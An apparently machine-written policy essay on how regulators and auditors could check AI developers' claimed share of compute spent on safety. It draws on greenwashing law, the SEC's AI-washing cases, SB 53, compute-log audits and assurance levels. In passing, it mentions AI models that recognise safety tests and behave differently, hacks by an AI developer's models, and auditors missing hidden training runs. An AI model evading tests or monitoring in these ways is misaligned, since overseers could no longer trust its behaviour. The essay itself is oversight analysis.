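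Canada went further than Europe for a time. Amendments to its Competition Act in June 2024 required companies to have adequate and proper tests behind claims about a product's environmental benefits. Claims about a whole business, such as a net-zero target, needed substantiation that followed an "internationally recognized methodology". The burden of proof was on the company. The maximum penalty for a first breach was the greater of C$10 million and three times the benefit from the claim, or 3% of worldwide revenue if the benefit could not be calculated. From June 2025, campaign groups and other private parties could ask the Competition Tribunal for permission to bring cases.

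Companies complained that they couldn't tell which methodologies qualified. The objection was fair, since Parliament had not named any, and for some kinds of claim there may have been none. In its November 2025 budget, the government moved to drop both the methodology requirement and private parties' ability to challenge these claims before the tribunal. Companies would still need evidence for their claims, but they would have more freedom to choose the method, and only the Competition Bureau would be likely to challenge them.

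If a rule of this kind required AI developers to use an internationally recognised method to calculate their safety share, it would in effect prohibit them from publishing the figure, because no such method exists.

### Companies that went silent

The day before the Canadian amendments became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil-sands producers, removed almost everything from its website. The group had been promoting a plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. It blamed uncertainty about the new rules. Campaigners call it "greenhushing" when a company keeps quiet about its environmental conduct or targets to avoid attack.

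A 2022 survey suggests that the habit extends beyond one country. South Pole, a Swiss company that sells carbon credits and climate advice, questioned 1,200 large companies, and about a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. South Pole has a commercial interest in companies talking about climate targets, and the survey relied on companies' own accounts of their plans. The survey predates the Canadian law, so fear of that law can't explain the result. In the United States, some companies have gone quiet because conservative politicians attacked them for caring about ESG at all.

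Whether the silence is a loss depends on which claims companies have stopped making. Critics of strict rules argue that honest and dishonest companies alike withdraw claims, because lawyers advise both to say less. Investors then have fewer targets to hold companies to, and companies have fewer competitors to compare themselves with. Tomar thought such comparisons were why emissions in the United States fell after they were published. Supporters reply that companies should not have been making claims they couldn't substantiate, and they see the deleted web pages as the law's first success.

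In April 2025, Royal Bank of Canada abandoned its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the Competition Act. It had also reviewed its method and concluded that it might not have measured some of the activities properly. Readers lost very little, since the total may have been wrong for years. But the bank also cited the Act when it declined to publish the ratio of its low-carbon to high-carbon energy financing, which investors had asked for. That was a greater loss, because investors could not work out the ratio themselves.

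Lyon and Maxwell's model predicted that penalties would make some companies disclose more and others go silent. Whether this happens is disputed and hard to settle, because outsiders can't see what the silent companies would have published. If an AI developer faced a penalty for publishing a false safety share but had no duty to publish one, it could comply by deleting the figure. A lawyer at Anthropic, for example, could easily recommend not repeating the 6% figure. A duty to report removes that option.

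### AI-washing

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed that its machine learning used clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to predict which companies would do well. It had never built that capability. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC brought both cases under the Advisers Act, which it had also used against BNY Mellon. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

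Later cases were larger or involved products the public could see. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but the great majority of orders needed a person's help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors allege that its true automation rate was effectively 0%, that contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate.

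These four cases concerned claims about what the AI could do rather than whether it was safe. Capability claims are comparatively easy to check. For example, one can observe whether a drive-through order needs a person. Consumer-protection authorities brought three other American cases that came closer to safety.

Evolv Technologies sold schools AI-based scanners that it said would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the scanners had missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing, and had flagged laptops and water bottles. Evolv paid no fine but agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned pupils' safety and ordinary product performance.

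A week later the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had advertised. Bias falls under responsible AI more than safety research, but "zero" is the kind of universal claim that led to enforcement against the fund managers.

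In the third case, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces settled in September 2024, paying nothing and denying wrongdoing. The settlement requires it to disclose what such a metric means and how it calculated the number whenever it uses one in marketing.

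That remedy suits a safety share better than a fine would. Texas made the company explain how it defined and calculated its hallucination rate, so that a hospital could judge whether "severe" covered the errors it feared. The attorney general did not have to establish the true rate, which would have required clinicians to read a huge number of summaries. At one severe error in 100,000 summaries, a check of 300,000 would be expected to find only three. A developer under the same order could still publish "26% of our compute goes to safety", but it would have to add that the figure included misuse filters.

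None of these cases involved a frontier developer or a claim about money, staff or compute for safety work. General laws against deception could apply to such a claim if it misled investors or customers, and California has since banned frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer preparing to sell shares faces the most legal risk because its statements about safety also reach investors, as Vale's did.

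## Laws and proposals for checking AI safety figures

American states and the European Union have begun to regulate frontier developers, mainly by requiring them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws rarely address how much a developer spends on safety, though some could penalize a developer for publishing a false figure. Several researchers want developers to regularly disclose how they divide their compute and have an outside auditor check those disclosures.

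### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of the most serious safety incidents.

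A framework has to cover subjects such as testing, cybersecurity and internal governance, but it doesn't have to state the money, staff or compute used for them. A developer could halve its safety budget without changing its framework if it still did everything the framework described.

However, SB 53 could apply to a safety share that a developer volunteers. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. "26% of our compute goes to preventing catastrophes" is clearly about managing catastrophic risk. "26% of our compute goes to safety" is less clearly so, because the developer could reply that the figure includes work on privacy and bias. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably protect an honest figure based on a broad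 definition of safety.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The hypothetical developer that gained $5 million from an inflated safety share would still have $4 million left after paying one maximum penalty, even if it was certain to be caught.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened California's AI safety bill after lobbying by the technology industry. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not include that requirement.

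California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer accused of inflating its safety share could also argue that its wording was ambiguous if it had not defined "safety".

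The law also did not cover the year's most prominent incident, the hack by OpenAI's models, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers risk designing rules badly if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. The report concludes that California needs more organisations that can verify these claims. It also leaves open how detailed developers' frameworks should be, so the state could still press developers to describe their safety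 resources.

Independent experts are hard to find. Since finishing their work on the report, for example, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### New York, Illinois, the EU and Congress

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require a safety spending figure either. Illinois has also enacted a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Going by that description, a safety share would matter in Illinois mainly if a developer included one in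 its published documents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses safety resources more directly. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to give appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people who manage the most serious risks. But it sets no minimum and does not require developers to publish the amounts.

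The European Commission's AI Office can ask developers for information to check whether they comply, though the public might never see the answers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover the limit is €600 million, so a false answer to the AI Office could cost far more than a false statement in California.

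Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced an AI transparency bill in the US Senate in September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The bill has not passed, so it does not yet require any disclosure. The FTC would be a natural choice for checking a safety share because it already brings cases over unsupported claims, as it did against Evolv, but it would need access to compute logs.

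A related proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would help readers interpret a safety team's headcount, but it would not show how much of the AI systems' work was for safety.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker want a new bill to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent organisations would verify monthly safety reports.

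To enforce such a limit, California would have to define total compute and decide which jobs count as self-improvement. Both definitions would also help anyone calculating the share of compute used for safety. But the limit would not set a minimum for safety, because a developer could comply by moving compute from self-improvement to serving customers.

### Liability for a securities filing

A false figure in a share prospectus is much riskier for a developer than the same figure in an SB 53 framework. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or, usually, that they relied on the statement. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they investigated reasonably and had good grounds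 to believe the statement, so they have their own reason to ask where a safety figure came from.

Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each and reports a safety share of 6%. It later admits that the safety share was 2%, and the stock price falls to $95. Buyers who still hold their shares could claim up to $5 a share, or $500 million in total. The company would owe less if it could show that part of the fall had another cause. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

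But the price might not fall. Investors who regard safety spending as a cost might be pleased to learn that the developer spends less on it than they thought. If the price stayed above $100, buyers would have no damages to claim. The SEC could still act, because it doesn't have to show that investors lost money. It would, however, have to argue that the figure mattered to a reasonable investor. That would be harder to argue about Alphabet, where AI research is one part of a very large business, than about a company that sells little except AI.

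Liability also depends on the type of filing. Investors who sue over a later annual or quarterly report usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Forecasts have special protection in these reports, but not in an initial public offering. A multi-year pledge like OpenAI's 20% would therefore carry more legal risk in a first prospectus than in later reports.

Financial accounts already contain some information about compute. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. An auditor therefore has to find out what each job was for and can't just count chips reserved for safety.

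### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for checking AI safety figures. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research. The procedure's reports, which they call "verified compute allocation disclosures", are meant to show competitors and the public whether a company has done this.

In the first step, the developer logs every job on its chips. For a research job, the entry records the job's owner, which chips it ran on and when, and which code and datasets it used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry links to that agent and to any further jobs or agents that the job launched. An auditor can therefore trace a chain of automated work back to its origin, which matters when one researcher directs hundreds of agents. For customers' requests, the log records the account, the model and the amount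 of text processed. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer's agreement prevents the developer from keeping it.

In the second step, the developer would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and classify the jobs. AI systems would do some of the classification and people would do the rest. The developer would also estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips, broken machines and new racks not yet in use.

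Dean and Larsen give invented figures for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse filters | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts as capabilities work, so capabilities' share of compute falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the difference goes to customers. Non-capabilities work rises less than threefold, from 4 units to 11, but its share of R&D compute rises from about 6% to 37% because total R&D shrinks from 68 units to 30. A reader who saw only the rise in R&D share would greatly overestimate the increase in safety work.

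In the third step, the developer publishes its figures in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method and the conversion rates between chips, estimates the error rate, and lists any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

These descriptions would give outsiders direct evidence of what a company calls non-capabilities work. If 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project:

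1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would also have to recognise the mistake from a description the company wrote, and a vague description such as "improving model reliability" could fit almost any project. The sample leaves out projects labelled as capabilities work, so it can't reveal safety work the company failed to count.

In the fourth step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland, who supports the same approach, thinks public disclosure is desirable but less essential than verification. That makes sense for a speed limit, which a regulator could enforce using confidential reports. But investors, employees and customers can't use a safety share that only the regulator sees.

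### The choice of disclosure channel

Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the disclosures through "a channel that punishes misreporting". They would begin with the SB 53 framework, then move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation with serious penalties. They concede executives could still lie, or staff could deceive them. But they expect legal liability to prompt much more checking inside the company, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure the figures were true.

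| Channel | Who can act on a false figure | Does intent matter? | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | California's attorney general | Good faith is a defence if the statement was also reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Registration statement for a share offering | Buyers of the shares; the SEC | Buyers need not prove it | Investors' losses, and SEC penalties |
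| Later annual or quarterly report | Investors; the SEC | Investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, and SEC penalties |

SB 53 is a workable starting point because a large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to report accurate compute figures every two weeks, missing or false figures could be violations. If all 26 reports in a year were false and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $26 million. But the promise would be voluntary, and the developer could remove it by publishing the revised framework with a justification.

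Financial filings would bring the figure to the attention of investors and senior executives, which seems to have helped in the mine-safety case. Companies publish these filings quarterly at most, so they could include only totals for a quarter or longer. This would suit a safety share well, since the timing of one large training run affects a quarterly figure less than one for a shorter period. Checking a slowdown would require more frequent reports because a developer could do a great deal of capabilities research in three months.

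Dean and Larsen also want companies to state explicitly that they are not mislabelling capabilities research or doing it on outside compute. Such a statement, like Mercer's promise to exclude gambling companies, would be fairly easy to disprove if it were false.

### An audit error of about 6%

Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional auditing measures, "we could limit error to ~6%", even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. (The resemblance to Anthropic's 6% safety share is a coincidence.) Their summary of the estimate doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which makes an enormous difference to a small category. The following table takes the example company that reports 4% of its compute as non-capabilities R&D:

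| If the error is 6% of | Error as a share of all compute | Possible true figure for non-capabilities R&D |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 percentage points | 0% to 10% |
| R&D compute | About 4 points | 0% to 8% |
| The category itself | About 0.24 points | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The first reading fits the proposal's purpose best, since the main worry is how much of a company's total compute could secretly go to capabilities. On that reading, an error of 6 points would be tolerable. A company that claimed to have cut capabilities from 66% to 20% of its compute might really be at 26%, but it would still have cut that share by more than half.

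The same error would make the 4% figure nearly meaningless, because a company that did no safety research could report 4% without exceeding the audit's margin of error. After the reallocation, the company reports 11%, but more than half of that could still be capabilities work. Under the second reading, the error is still as large as the figure being checked, so the audit would be precise enough to check a safety share only under the third.

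An audit of a safety share therefore needs its own margin of error. Sampling 300 jobs from within the safety category, as in the earlier example, measures the error relative to that category. A sample of 300 jobs from all compute would include only about 12 non-capabilities R&D jobs, far too few to estimate how many were mislabelled.

### Westover and Sheffield's definition of capabilities activities

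Dean and Larsen define capabilities research fairly loosely. They consider the exact definition unimportant as long as companies can't substantially advance capabilities using compute labeled as something else. Westover and Sheffield try to be more precise, and want their definition to meet three conditions. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The definition should still work when companies adjust or redescribe their projects to avoid the limit. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

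They point out that the simplest definition meeting all three conditions would count everything an AI company does as capabilities. They reject it because a narrower definition lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and lets them keep serving customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

Their definition of capabilities R&D therefore excludes some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If a developer reports 4% of its compute as non-capabilities R&D, some of that could be work on product features unrelated to safety. The developer would have to report the two kinds of work separately for anyone to derive a safety share.

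Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount capabilities because, for their purpose, undercounting is much worse. Suppose a company may use at most 20 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities. If it passes off 5 units of capabilities research as safety, it really uses 25 units and exceeds the limit by a quarter. If it instead has to count 5 units of safety research as capabilities, it uses only 15 units for real capabilities work, and the slowdown still happens. For a safety share, the two mistakes are equally large. If the true figure is 10 units, the company reports 15 after the first mistake and 5 after the second.

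Overcounting capabilities research would discourage some useful safety work, even as part of a slowdown. Mixed-purpose research that counts toward a limited capabilities allowance competes with projects that are better for business. A company might then drop the training method that makes its next model more honest and keep the one that makes it better at programming. The limit could still reduce risk overall by slowing development.

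Westover and Sheffield also suggest that if experts find the definition too hard to apply, it could drop the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Dropping the safety exception would be reasonable for controlling speed, but disclosures would then include each developer's safety research in its capabilities figure instead of reporting it separately.

Another way to identify safety work is to require that it be published. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes requirements for how developers allocate compute, and Gan describes the organisation's proposal for minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent safety research". If only published projects counted as safety research, outside researchers could read them and judge whether they were really about safety. They couldn't tell from a paper how much compute a project had used,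 though, and some research on dangerous capabilities shouldn't be public.

### Levels of AI assurance

The auditors in these proposals would need standards for how deeply to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI assurance levels, or AALs. They cover a developer's safety and security practices in general, but the levels differ considerably in how much an auditor can learn about compute:

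| Level | Typical length | Evidence about compute | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Compute allocation records and samples of logs | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
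| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounts with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 would be of little use for checking a safety share, because the auditor relies on the company's statements and mainly tests a model. AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor sees how the company allocates compute. It could catch careless classification and perhaps a favourable choice of reporting week. But it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so it could miss an undisclosed cluster of chips that belongs in the denominator. The auditor needs AAL-3 to reliably find large hidden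 training runs, and AAL-4 to reliably find small ones.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. A developer that wants its safety share audited now would therefore have to use a check that is less reliable if the developer is dishonest.

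The name of AAL-1, "limited assurance", could cause confusion because accountants use the same term for their lighter check of a sustainability report. The two involve quite different work, so a developer could truthfully advertise "limited assurance" of its safety practices after three weeks of model testing that included no review of compute logs. To avoid confusion, an assurance statement would have to name the standard and the figures it covers.

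Some of the paper's other recommendations address problems found in sustainability assurance. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, so a developer could not get its own definition of safety certified without question. An oversight body modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors would supervise the auditors, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Audit conclusions would lapse when their main assumptions no longer held. For a safety share, that could happen when a developer reorganised its research teams or changed how it labelled jobs.

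A law could also place evaluators inside the company permanently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports Amodei's proposal that all frontier developers should have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". Such access would let evaluators check what share of its resources a developer devotes to safety, but it would not by itself require the developer to calculate or publish that figure.

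### Secrecy and cost

Developers can reasonably object that compute figures reveal their plans. If a company's fortnightly reports showed capabilities R&D jumping from 64% to 75% of compute, rivals might infer that it had begun a large training run. Reporting a quarterly average, or delaying publication by a few months, would hide most of this. Percentages also conceal a company's total compute, unless it publishes another figure that lets readers calculate it. A company that said 4% of its compute went to safety, and elsewhere mentioned using 20,000 chips for safety, would reveal that it had the equivalent of about 500,000 chips.

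Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers share details of training, including compute, only with governments. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. A safety share is hard to place in this scheme because its numerator concerns safeguards and its denominator concerns training. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap for alignment techniques, which can be both safeguards and capabilities. One compromise would be to publish the percentage and give the underlying amounts to a regulator.

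As further protection, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share. The full report would go to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a shorter version. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets from their published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the complete version for five years. If such a document included a safety share, the attorney general could therefore ask for the missing detail later.

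Outside checking can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services when it investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from the agents, many of them extremely long, but was not sure that the AI was reading them correctly. It also had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute, so the company under investigation controlled how quickly the investigators could work. An auditor of compute logs could avoid this by using its own model, or at least by agreeing on the limits in advance.

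Even so, a few million dollars a year is very little for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments. Finding enough qualified people is the more serious constraint, especially if reports appear every two weeks. The check of 600 workloads described earlier takes about 1,200 hours, so an auditor who repeated it every two weeks would need about 15 full-time specialists for each developer and would trace more than 15,000 workloads a year. A quarterly check would take less than a sixth of the work.

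Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, raises the related concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a stronger objection to tests of a model's behaviour than to an audit of its developer's compute, because a new model may recognise a safety test and behave differently, but the hours its training job ran are still logged. An auditor would find it harder to decide what the job was for, particularly as AI agents design more of the experiments and fewer have a human researcher who can explain why they were run.
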